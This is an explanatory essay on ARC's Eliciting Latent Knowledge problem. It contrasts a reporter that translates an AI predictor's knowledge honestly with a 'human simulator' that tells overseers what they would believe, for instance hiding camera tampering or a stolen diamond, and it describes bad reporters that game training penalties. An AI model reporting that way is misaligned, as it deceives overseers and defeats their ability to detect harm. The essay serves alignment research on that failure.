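| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Forms when two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it in 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it in 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it in 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays into it in 1% of steps |
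| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it in 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active emits it in 0.1% of steps |

Players of the game would recognise D as a glider, a pattern ARC used again in a 2022 example about the causes of correlations. If a D is at location (4, 10) at step 30, a person in this universe can tell that it will be at (5, 11) at step 34, because they know how Ds move. The predictor has no variable for Ds, but it can make the same forecast by applying the rules to every cell four times.

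The predictor has learned the true rules. It starts with a probability for each history of the cells that obeys them. It then discards the histories that don't match the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. To forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories at random, according to these probabilities, and reads off the later counts. The people reason the same way about histories of objects, and give a low probability to any history in which an object behaves unusually.

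For simplicity, every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain location at a certain time. The direct translator answers like this:

1. Look up the pattern of cells that makes up the object.
2. Check which of the predictor's cell histories contain that pattern at the right place and time.
3. Add up the predictor's probabilities for those histories.

The human simulator never looks for the pattern:

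1. For each of the predictor's cell histories, work out the counts that people would observe.
2. Run the human's inference on those counts to get a probability for each history of objects.
3. Add up the probabilities of the object histories that have the object at the right place and time.
4. Average the results over all the cell histories, weighted by the predictor's probabilities.

Let *P*(w) be the probability that the predictor gives to a cell history w. The two answers are then

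direct translator: Σ *P*(w) · [1 if w contains the pattern, otherwise 0]

human simulator: Σ *P*(w) · *H*(object present | counts in w),

where both sums run over all the predictor's histories and *H* again stands for the human's probabilities. The formulas differ only in the last factor, which is a fact about the cells for the translator and a human opinion about the counts for the simulator.

Suppose an unfamiliar arrangement of cells changes the counts exactly as a passing D would. The translator finds no D in that history and adds nothing to its total, while the simulator adds nearly all of the history's probability. People who label such an episode from the counts will say there was a D, so their labels favour the simulator.

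In this universe, each object is a definite pattern of cells, so there is no doubt about what the functions fᵢ should do. This makes the universe a clear test case for a breaker.

### When translation costs more than simulation

A preference for simple or fast reporters might seem to favour the translator, since it only looks things up, while the simulator must include a whole human model. Christiano and colleagues therefore compare how complicated the two reporters are to specify and how much computation they need.

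Specifying the translator requires a description of every object's pattern, whose length grows in proportion to the number of cells. Specifying the simulator requires a description of how people expect objects to behave, which grows more slowly. For example, "Moves diagonally at speed 1" is equally short whether the moving object has five cells or ten thousand. The other parts of both reporters are assumed to be simple.

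The computation follows the same trend. The translator has to compare every cell of the pattern with the cells at the location in question, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator does most of its work finding which object histories fit the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a universe with larger objects also observe it more coarsely, so that the simulator's work grows more slowly than the number of cells.

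They give no actual figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that for an object of *n* cells the translator needs *n* units and the simulator needs 100√*n*. For a D, which has five cells, the translator needs 5 units and the simulator about 224. At 10,000 cells, both need 10,000 units. At a million cells, the translator needs 1,000,000 units and the simulator only 100,000.

The objects in the table are so small that the translator would probably need fewer computational resources than the human simulator for all of them. The counterexample requires a universe where the things people care about consist of vastly more cells, which is a reasonable assumption given how many atoms a diamond contains. Christiano and colleagues conclude only that translation may need more resources than simulation if the patterns are large enough. In that case, a training process biased towards small or fast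 reporters would favour the human simulator.

A builder could contest some of the assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the counts from a cell history takes little computation, but counting the live cells in a single block requires looking at a million cells. The simulator avoids this work only if it can reuse counts that the predictor has already computed for its forecast.

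The translator may also be able to describe a large pattern briefly. A diamond is a crystal, so a small unit and a rule for repeating it are enough to describe a stone of any size. This wouldn't work for a person, or for a machine with many different parts. The breaker can choose an object without such regularity, so this objection limits the range of the counterexample but doesn't refute it.

### Earlier statements of the problem

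Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" in roughly the same way as earlier authors. They say that anyone who finds ELK important should give much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was interested in the problem long before ARC.

The earliest account they know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent that adopts a new model of the world while its goal still refers to the old one. For example, its goal may be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, but its new quantum model may not refer to atoms. If *U* is the agent's utility function, which gives a value to each state of the old model, the agent needs a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. It can then value a new state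 by translating it back and applying *U*.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a function in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that makes the two models match each other best, both in how their states change after an action and in what they predict the sensors will show. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end.

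Christiano and colleagues think de Blanc's method has the same weakness as the training strategies they reject. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that state X looks to people like state Y. The method gets its best score by translating X as Y, because this exactly reproduces how the human model behaves. The correct translation would be "a situation in which the sensors show Y". De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped it would open the question rather than settle it, so he had not claimed it would work in such a case.

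Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* poses the task of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the program represents it. If the program can only consider universes made of classical atoms, its best explanation of quantum experiments is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics. It will then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. ARC's predictor only has to answer questions about what it already represents, so it doesn't have to keep pursuing a goal as its model of physics changes.

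In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing, for example if a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as ontology identification, with an emphasis somewhere between the older discussions and ELK.

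Model splintering happens when a new model divides an old concept and leaves it unclear how a goal that used the concept should apply. Arbital also has an example of this, in which a diamond-making program learns about neutrons and then has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Christiano and colleagues call model splintering the "other half" of ontology identification and set it aside. In model splintering, a translation already handles the clear cases, and the problem is how to extend it.

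ARC kept the task of mapping an AI's model onto a human's but narrowed it to straightforward questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a sensor. Earlier authors often wanted a translation that would still work for plans that take the world into unfamiliar states. ARC also focused on models trained by gradient descent to predict, although Christiano and colleagues regard this as mostly a difference of framing. But they are less inclined than earlier authors to assume that the inside of a predictor will look like a model of the world at all. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification" but decided, after talking to other researchers, that the differences justified a new term.

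### Hard cases for narrow elicitation

Narrow elicitation requires right answers only to questions that are unambiguous in human terms, so it matters how often those terms become ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by asking about causes. If people look safe on camera, the owner wants to know why. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, actors may be pretending to be happy, or tiny computers may control some of the people's neurons. In each of these alternatives, the scene looks normal only because somebody has worked to make it look that way.

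The reporter must distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others. If the ordinary explanation is false, the reporter doesn't have to describe what actually happened, which may involve technology nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that things look normal by chance, because the owner would still learn that the ordinary explanation is false.

One hard case in "Eliciting latent knowledge" is a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. An AI represents the world as fields that change constantly, while its users think of solid objects that persist. A user asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should say yes, even though its own model may have no persistent chair. In the user's model, the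 chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

If someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on principles unknown to humans. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same chair, and the reporter may leave that question open. But it would still be false to say that nothing has happened. Narrow elicitation therefore requires the reporter to be right about what happened to the chair, but not to decide whether it is still the same chair.

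The strawberry case is similar. Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The reporter has to distinguish the result from a strawberry that somebody picked from a plant, since the explanations for how they got there are completely different. It doesn't have to say whether the result is really a strawberry, because people have no clear rule for which arrangements of atoms count as one.

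A determined AI could also have made the plant, perhaps with the correct DNA. The user can then ask where the plant came from and expect to hear that it grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues think the user can trace this history back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and that nobody would doubt was a strawberry plant.

In the Game of Life, by contrast, the direct translator needs only the current pattern of cells, because a pattern counts as a glider however it came about. For chairs and strawberries, the translator must recognise ordinary causes as well as patterns in the predictor's terms. That may be hard if the predictor reasons from a tangle of correlations, which is the mismatch that worries Christiano and colleagues most. The Game of Life example therefore shows how translation can require a lot of computation when the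 right translation is obvious, but it doesn't show how to find the right translation when it isn't.

In the miasma case, the human concept itself is mistaken. The AI has learned that viruses cause flu, while its users attribute it to bad air, or miasma. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to explain viruses or to assess the miasma theory. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the users' theory is too poor to make any answer unambiguous.

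*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes how the reporter should ideally answer. If ten people fall ill after a party and the users' only explanation for such a cluster is miasma, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes these clusters and "miasma" is the users' word for it. If a terrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the reporter should not blame miasma, even though the users probably would. The paper treats the exact behaviour wanted here as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning.

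The case shows that narrow elicitation has no fixed boundary. Unlike "miasma", "diamond" is clear enough for a false answer to count as a failure, but Christiano and colleagues have no test for how accurate a concept has to be. They expect unclear cases to matter less for safety than one might fear, because something has already gone wrong if it has become debatable whether people are alive and healthy.

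## What it means to reduce one problem to another

Ontology identification covers fewer kinds of predictor than ELK does, but that alone doesn't settle whether ELK reduces to it. People use "reduce" for at least three different claims. When they say that a problem A reduces to a narrower problem B, they may mean that solving B is enough to solve A, that anyone who solves A must also solve B, or only that every method people have tried on A fails on B.

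### Three claims about Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem provides an example of each claim. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2.

A strict reduction of problem A to problem B shows that a solution to B, together with some known steps, solves A. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, it is enough to prove it for exponent 4 and for the odd primes, because every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. If positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfied x¹⁵ + y¹⁵ = z¹⁵, then x⁵, y⁵ and z⁵ would satisfy the equation for exponent 3, because x¹⁵ = (x⁵)³. A proof for exponent 3 rules this out.

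Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, uses "reduction" in this sense but adds that the known steps must take little computation. Without that condition, the steps could include solving A from scratch. If steps that meet the condition turn any solution to B into a solution to A, then B is at least as hard as A. A strict reduction of ELK to ontology identification would therefore show that ontology identification, though narrower, is at least as hard as ELK, apart from the computation the extra steps require.

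When B is a special case of A, solving A also solves B. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents includes a proof for exponent 4. Fermat proved that case himself, but his proof left the odd primes open, and the general proof came only in the 1990s.

A special case can still be enough to solve the whole problem if somebody finds the missing steps. Squaring is the special case of multiplication in which both numbers are the same. Yet a machine that can only add, subtract, halve and square can multiply any two numbers, because

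xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

For 7 and 5, the formula gives (144 − 49 − 25) / 2 = 35. A method for multiplying can obviously square numbers too, but using a method for squaring to multiply requires the formula.

Eliminating some cases of a problem is a claim about what a particular method can solve. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer developed a method that proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. A complete proof therefore needed more than this method. This didn't mean that the theorem was impossible to prove for exponent 37, and mathematicians later proved all three exceptions in other ways. Nor did it mean that a proof for 37 would prove the theorem for every other exponent.

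### Which claims apply to ontology identification

Ontology identification is a special case of ELK under the worst-case standard, which requires an ELK method to work for every coherent predictor, including one that does inference in an unfamiliar Bayes net. Without that standard, a method could elicit everything real networks know and still be useless for ontology identification, because real networks might never do inference in an unfamiliar Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues describe this possibility as one of the hopes of people who expect alignment to work out in practice.

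The failure of the three data strategies supports an argument by elimination. As with Kummer's method, the failure is evidence about the approaches people had thought of. It leaves open whether ontology identification has a solution and what one would do for the rest of ELK.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim a strict reduction. They give two figures for ontology identification's share of the remaining difficulty, 50 and 5 per cent, and neither fits a strict reduction, because a solution would leave half the work at 50 per cent and nearly all of it at 5 per cent. The figures reflect the researchers' ignorance, rather than a calculation, about what remains once the predictor can do more than inference. They think this is very hard to judge before they understand the narrower problem.

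*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* comes closer to claiming sufficiency when it discusses what ELK would do for alignment as a whole. It suggests that a worst-case solution to ELK, combined with imitative generalization, amplification and a procedure for scoring predicted futures, may be enough to construct a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. It lists these steps while acknowledging that each has many potential problems. The steps from ontology identification back to ELK are much less definite.

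Christiano nevertheless thought the problem important because of how he arrived at it. He started from a more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a competent agent that pursues its own goals. He hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself. But if the agent cared about something simple in its own model, such as what the sensors show, people who adopted that model would still not know how to use it for their own purposes, or whether the agent's plans were dangerous. Ontology identification was the most obvious obstacle to this approach. It is therefore a necessary step in one plan for dealing with such agents, though not necessarily the only hard one.

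Assigning a single share of the difficulty to ontology identification may also be misleading. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. A large group of these problems concerns granularity, as when a new model represents the same things in finer detail. If the thesis is right, a method could solve the mismatch between atoms and solid objects without making progress on the messy mismatches that worry ARC most.

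### Predictors that learn and plan

Restricting ELK to ontology identification sets aside learned optimization, which Christiano and colleagues tentatively regard as the other key difficulty. For example, a predictor might build faster models of parts of the world, learn heuristics that serve a goal, contain processes that compete with each other, or copy ways of thinking from its surroundings. Inference in a Bayes net is a kind of optimization, but "learned optimization" here refers only to predictors that create new models inside their own computation.

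In one example, the camera shows several unfamiliar drones entering the SmartVault. The predictor trains a small model of how they interact and uses it to forecast the rest of the video. This model may represent the fact that one drone is about to jam the camera. The reporter cannot have learned in advance how to read the model, because the model did not exist until the predictor received the video. The reporter therefore has to train an inner reporter for it. With a competitive solution to ELK, this adds little computation to the learning the predictor already does for each such video.

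The outer reporter might train the inner reporter by ordinary gradient descent to give the answers a person would give, which would repeat the baseline strategy's failure one level down. Christiano and colleagues call this strategy the meta-human-simulator. Researchers who know about that failure would choose a safer method, but the outer reporter's training doesn't favor the safer method, because the ordinary one fits the training labels just as well.

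Christiano and colleagues sketch three remedies:

- **Imitative generalization.** The system learns to locate the inner learner and shows it to people during training. They apply a solution to ELK to it themselves, and use the result to answer questions they could not otherwise label. The outer reporter then learns from these answers to do the same. The hope is that locating the inner learner is easier than learning the whole bad strategy, which has to locate it too.
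- **A certificate.** A solution to ELK provides evidence that an answer is good. For example, the evidence might be that the answer comes from the fastest function that handles a broad range of questions well. The trainers could ask the model to supply similar evidence from its own search for an inner reporter.
- **Doing nothing.** Some solutions might pass from the outer level to the inner one unchanged. A rule that rewards the reporter for relying on early parts of the predictor's computation might also encourage the inner reporter to rely on early parts of the inner model. The researchers do not find this particularly plausible for that rule or any other they consider.

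In another example, the predictor contains an inner model of the world and uses it to plan. The predictor might have a scratchpad and choose a sequence of calculations that it expects to improve its forecast. Knowledge can then arise both in the inner model and in any algorithm that the predictor runs on the scratchpad. Christiano and colleagues say that this reduces ELK for the predictor to two smaller instances of ELK.

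This is the closest they come to a strict reduction. To complete it, they would have to show that the splitting eventually stops, that every final piece is a case of ontology identification, and that one of the remedies can recombine the answers. They have shown none of this, and they give a reason to doubt the second. The predictor might design a new kind of AI that works nothing like inference in a probabilistic model and run it on the scratchpad. They leave that possibility to future people and AI systems, and want only to make sure that an aligned AI would be motivated to deal with it.

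### The base case

Christiano and colleagues chose to work on ontology identification because they see it as the "base case". In a proof by induction, the base case is the proof that a statement holds for the first number, and the next step is to prove that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Christiano and colleagues expect any solution for learned optimization to build on a solution for simpler predictors. They start with the simpler predictors because these are easy to study without thinking about inner learners, and because it is hard to encourage an inner learner to do the right thing before knowing what that is.

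That is a good reason to study ontology identification first, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in each problem. In many inductive proofs, the base case takes one line and the step from each number to the next is the hard part. The researchers find it plausible that learned optimization will be straightforward once they have solved ontology identification, but also that it will contain most of the difficulty. But if somebody gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they think a combination of existing ideas might work for ontology identification and would almost certainly break down for large enough models with learned optimization.

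Christiano and colleagues call the two difficulties "genres of counterexamples" because the boundary between them is vague. They are fairly sceptical of research that assumes one is solved and focuses on the other, since key difficulties are likely to "slip through the conceptual cracks".

A penalty meant to favour the direct translator might instead produce a reporter that itself searches for clever ways to satisfy the penalty. One could count this as a failure to solve ontology identification, or as a case of learned optimization in the reporter. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that their techniques are already quite close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining difficulty comes from learned optimization. Classifying failures this way would make ontology identification a smaller part of the problem, even if nobody had found a better reporter.

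They partly run the risk they warn about, since they study ontology identification without a solution to learned optimization. They limit it by treating the remedies as rough hopes and by not assuming that success on the base case would solve the rest.

### Mistakes in the labels

Assuming that the labels are perfect sets aside another problem: the human simulator can copy the labellers' mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has put more weight on this problem. Christiano and colleagues understand him to expect that the best possible classifier of the training labels will always model the person who produced them.

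They reply that a training method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will also have some margin of error. Suppose a training penalty adds 50 more units to the human simulator's loss than to the direct translator's, and each wrong label adds one unit to the translator's loss. The translator then has the lower total loss as long as the labels contain fewer than 50 errors. Nobody can calculate the real margin before finding such a method, so it makes sense to look for the method first. The argument doesn't show that the margin will be large enough.

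Christiano and colleagues write that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, they can tolerate any label error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If they need a billion examples without a single error, they put the required rate at about one in a billion. The rate would have to be lower than that, because at one in a billion, a billion labels would contain one error on average and have only about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

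The researchers nevertheless think the necessary accuracy is achievable, because people do not have to label everything. The trainers could penalise an answer only if a person can point to another that is unambiguously better. This makes the training much more forgiving but also less informative. For instance, if the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent probability was not unambiguously wrong. They think drawing many samples from the predictor, instead of asking for a single probability, can get around this limitation.

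An AI critic could also point out how a labeller might be mistaken, so that people label only the cases where they remain confident. If a few bad labels still determined which reporter training produced, the trainers could look for examples with an unusually large influence on the result, then remove or recheck them. That would take much less work than labelling a billion examples with extreme care.

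These ideas are reasonable, but they may work least well where ELK is hardest. In those cases, the honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to need a lot of data, which creates more opportunities for error. Letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor is one way to reduce the data needed, but this may favour the human simulator.

### A reporter that borrows the predictor's model of people

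Christiano's earlier writing on the subject focused on a human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together, but they set that case aside and focus on a reporter that builds its own model of a person.

Their argument resembles a strict reduction. A reporter prevented from borrowing the predictor's model could still build its own, which may still be simpler than direct translation. A method that prevents this would have to exploit something other than simplicity, and in most other respects the two kinds of simulator behave alike. They infer that the case without borrowing is harder, so a solution to it should cover both. The case without borrowing is also a more general counterexample, since it works even if the predictor knows nothing about people.

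The inference is weakest for penalties on computation. If the predictor has already worked out what a person would believe, a reporter that borrows the result avoids most of the computation needed to simulate that person. A penalty could then be large enough to rule out a reporter that does the whole simulation itself but too small to rule out one that borrows. Anyone who solves the version of the problem that excludes borrowing would still have to check this case.

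Christiano and colleagues doubt that borrowing makes the problem easier. It might help methods that fail only when the predictor is very simple compared with the translator, because a predictor that contains a model of people must be fairly complex. But both reporters fully describe how people answer questions, so both account equally well for the part of the predictor that models people. Any advantage for the direct translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor, which brings the problem back to a predictor that contains no model of people.

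### Turner's reduction to an encoder

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a more direct claim of reduction in a proposal for ELK. He assumed the AI and the human both reason with Bayes nets and that the trainers have a perfect simulation of the human labeller's net. The trainers freeze this simulation so that training cannot change it, then force the AI to do part of its thinking inside it.

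Suppose the system has *n* steps to make a forecast, and the human net runs for a fraction *p* of them. The AI first runs for *n*(1 − *p*)/2 steps. An encoder then writes the AI's conclusions into the human net, which runs for *pn* steps, and a decoder carries the results back to the AI for the remaining *n*(1 − *p*)/2 steps. If *p* is one third, each of the three stages takes a third of the steps. At the end, the encoder writes the AI's final state into the human net, and a reporter reads the answers from there. Training rewards both accurate forecasts and correct answers.

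This approach aims to make translation useful for prediction. The human net can contribute to the forecast only if it receives information in a form it can use, and Turner hoped the best form would be an honest translation of what the AI had worked out. If the encoder faithfully translates the AI's concepts into human ones, the reporter only has to look up the relevant human nodes. Turner concluded that narrow ELK reduces to finding the intended encoder and reporter.

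This is a strict reduction, since anyone who had the two parts could combine them to get honest answers. However, the encoder does what the direct translator does in ARC's account, so the main difficulty remains. The reduction does make the reporter's job easier, because the human net stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. Turner starts by assuming Bayes nets, so he reduces something closer to ontology identification than to ELK in general, although he thought the design needed only some meaningful notion of how long each side thinks.

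The useful part of the proposal is the new pressure it puts on the encoder. An encoder that made the human net believe what a person would believe after watching the video would waste time the human net could have spent improving the forecast. A more sophisticated bad encoder might translate honestly while the AI was still thinking and simulate a person only when the reporter was about to answer. To prevent this, Turner proposed varying *p* and the moment of the handover at random, so that the encoder could not tell the two situations apart.

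Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a counterexample that these changes do not rule out. The encoder could show the human net what extra, imaginary cameras would record. In training, these views would be accurate and help with the forecast. Later, a plan might fool the imaginary cameras as well, and the human net would not detect that the diamond was gone. Turner accepted that this defeats the proposal in the worst case, and estimated a 90 per cent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

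### Whether the narrower problem asks for too much

*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives another reason to think that ontology identification might be harder than it looks. Suppose a procedure, given a limited set of labelled cases, always produces a reporter that says "yes" only when "yes" is correct, and that can correctly label at least one new case. One could add that case to the labels and run the procedure again, indefinitely. In the limit, this would produce a perfect oracle, able to answer even questions where human concepts are still unclear. If that seems impossible without a full understanding of human values, then the procedure may be impossible too.

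The argument depends on which cases one allows. Narrow elicitation covers only questions with unambiguous answers, so a procedure for it may stop once it has labelled them all. The argument therefore counts against a version of ontology identification that extends human concepts without limit, which is more than ARC asks for.

### Three tests of "easier"

One test is whether ontology identification leaves fewer ways for a strategy to fail. The breaker can no longer use the meta-human-simulator, labelling mistakes, or a reporter that borrows the predictor's model of people. But the original human simulator remains, which was enough to defeat the baseline strategy. To pass this test, ontology identification would need a strategy with no known counterexample in that setting, even if the strategy still fails on ELK in general.

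The restriction should also make new methods available, as reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to another problem did. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations. The conjecture covered far more than the theorem, but mathematicians had tools for elliptic curves that they could not apply directly to Fermat's equation. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, used such tools to prove enough of the conjecture to complete the proof. Reducing ELK to ontology identification helps in this way only if assuming a probabilistic model lets a builder do something that was not possible for ELK as a whole.

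Finally, a solution to ontology identification has to extend to the full problem. It would need to work for predictors that learn and plan, tolerate the mistakes people actually make, and remain competitive with these additions. A method that passed the other tests and failed this one would still be a real result, as Fermat's proof for exponent 4 was, but ELK would remain unsolved.

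## Whether a training penalty can favour the direct translator

In ontology identification, the human simulator and the direct translator still fit the training labels equally well. A builder who wants the direct translator therefore has to judge a reporter by how it computes its answers, as well as by the answers themselves. When the Alignment Research Center announced its prizes, it suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK and that a solution probably needed a training loss term that depends on the model's internal structure.

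Christiano and colleagues consider five such terms, or regularizers. With each of them, training minimises

question loss + λ · penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same question loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins for any value of λ. For each penalty they describe a case in which a bad reporter wins.

### Complexity

One complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. This might seem to favour the direct translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, not a whole human model.

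A builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs only a few definitions, while the simulator still needs the entire human model. Even one trustworthy reporter would help, because the trainers could require a general reporter to match its answers.

However, the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's size also depends on the predictor. Suppose the reporter has to count the people in a room. The translator's definition of a person may be short if the predictor represents solid bodies, but it gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. The definition may eventually become longer than the description of the whole human model, as it can in the Game of Life example.

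Christiano and colleagues admit that this series of physical theories isn't realistic and can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be complex for existing networks.

### Computation time

Another option is to penalise the time the reporter takes to answer, because the direct translator might need only to look up a few variables. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require reading many of them, and even a quick operation on each adds up.

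But the simulator's work can grow too, because it does the best inference it can and some inference problems, such as deciphering an encrypted message, are practically impossible. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

To exploit the advantage, the trainers need labelled questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Encryption doesn't automatically provide them, because the predictor may also be unable to read the message, and then both reporters fail. In the counterexample, the training questions require only easy inference in the human net. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever dataset would avoid this, and they say the approach is much more promising than those they had already rejected.

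### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes its variables in some order, and its forecast of the video comes last, or furthest "downstream". It seems suspicious if a reporter needs the finished video to say where the diamond is, because the predictor must have worked out what happens to the diamond along the way. The builder can therefore use

penalty = the predictor's computation up to the variables the reporter reads + the reporter's own computation.

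Without the last term, a reporter could read only the inputs and repeat all the predictor's work without penalty. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode achieves the same effect as this term by giving the reporter only the inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor generates its variables. The reporter then has to recompute any variable it uses, and later variables take longer to recompute.

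Suppose a robber steals the diamond at step 20 of a 100-step forecast and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. (The step numbers are invented.) The translator can stop at step 20 and answer that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to continue to step 100, because the screen might rip at step 90 and reveal the theft to anyone watching.

A different bad reporter can beat both of them. It reports that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* a human will believe that it is. Suppose the robber tampers with the camera at step 10 and will steal the diamond at step 20 only if nobody can ever find out. At step 10 it is unclear whether the robber will steal the diamond, but already clear that no viewer will believe it was stolen. The bad reporter stops there and reports that the diamond is safe.

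The penalty can favour this shortcut if it saves computation on any training examples. The shortcut also causes no errors in training, because with perfect labels the diamond is safe in every training episode where people believe it is.

### Working with many predictors

The direct translator resembles a dictionary for one particular language. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. In a different predictor these nodes would stand for other things, and the answers would be gibberish. The simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos the same way. This suggests adding

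log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

to the penalty for complexity. A reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. Nobody can count all these predictors, so the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues searches for a simpler predictor with which the reporter still works. The more the search can simplify the predictor, the larger the penalty.

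The logarithm measures how much information one needs to pick out the actual predictor from those that work with the reporter. Let the description of the predictor take *P* bits, the translator *T* bits and the simulator *S* bits. Knowing the translator rules out many predictors and so saves *G* bits in describing the right one, while knowing the simulator saves almost nothing. The total penalties are then

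direct translator: T + P − G

human simulator: S + P

and the translator wins if G is greater than T − S. For example, let T = 500, S = 200, P = 1,000 and G = 400. The translator's total is 1,100 bits and the simulator's is 1,200.

But the translator can't save more bits than it takes to describe the predictor. If the predictor takes only 100 bits to describe, the translator's total is at least 500 bits and the simulator's is at most 300. Christiano and colleagues point out that a huge predictor can still have a short description, for example if it applies the same simple laws of physics to every atom.

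Their bad reporter for this case memorises the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen part of the predictor against the memorised copy. If the two differ, it answers nonsensically, and otherwise it simulates a human. It works with only one predictor, so the logarithm is zero, and the memorised copy adds only 100 bits.

### Inconsistency across inputs

All these penalties use one input at a time. The trainers could instead compare the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose two episodes are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that episode, it may be reporting what people would notice.

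Christiano and colleagues compare this to the result in complexity theory that a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question, but two provers have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked, which is often infeasible unless the answers are true. Similarly, if a reporter can't predict which inputs the trainers will compare, honesty might be the easiest way for it to stay consistent.

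### Strange correlations

The most precise example of such a check uses correlations between answers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across the action sequences in question, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened.

Some action sequences have an innocuous-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. People can see X but don't know that it matters. If tampering and stopping the robber are independent, the probabilities given X are as follows.

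| Event, given X | Predictor | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.01% |
| The diamond looks safe | 49.51% | 1.99% |

The last row shows the chance that at least one of the two events happens, which Christiano and colleagues round to 50 and 2 per cent.

The human simulator takes the predictor's forecast of the video and applies human inference to it. When the diamond looks safe, the human gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199 each, or about 50 per cent. The human's probability that both happened is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5 per cent. The diamond looks safe in only 49.51 per cent of cases, so the simulator's overall probabilities are these three figures multiplied by 0.4951.

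| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues put the chance that the simulator reports both events at 0.5 per cent, but they leave out the last multiplication. The correct value is about 0.25 per cent. This strengthens their example, because the simulator reports both events about 25 times less often than it would if they were independent, not 12 times.

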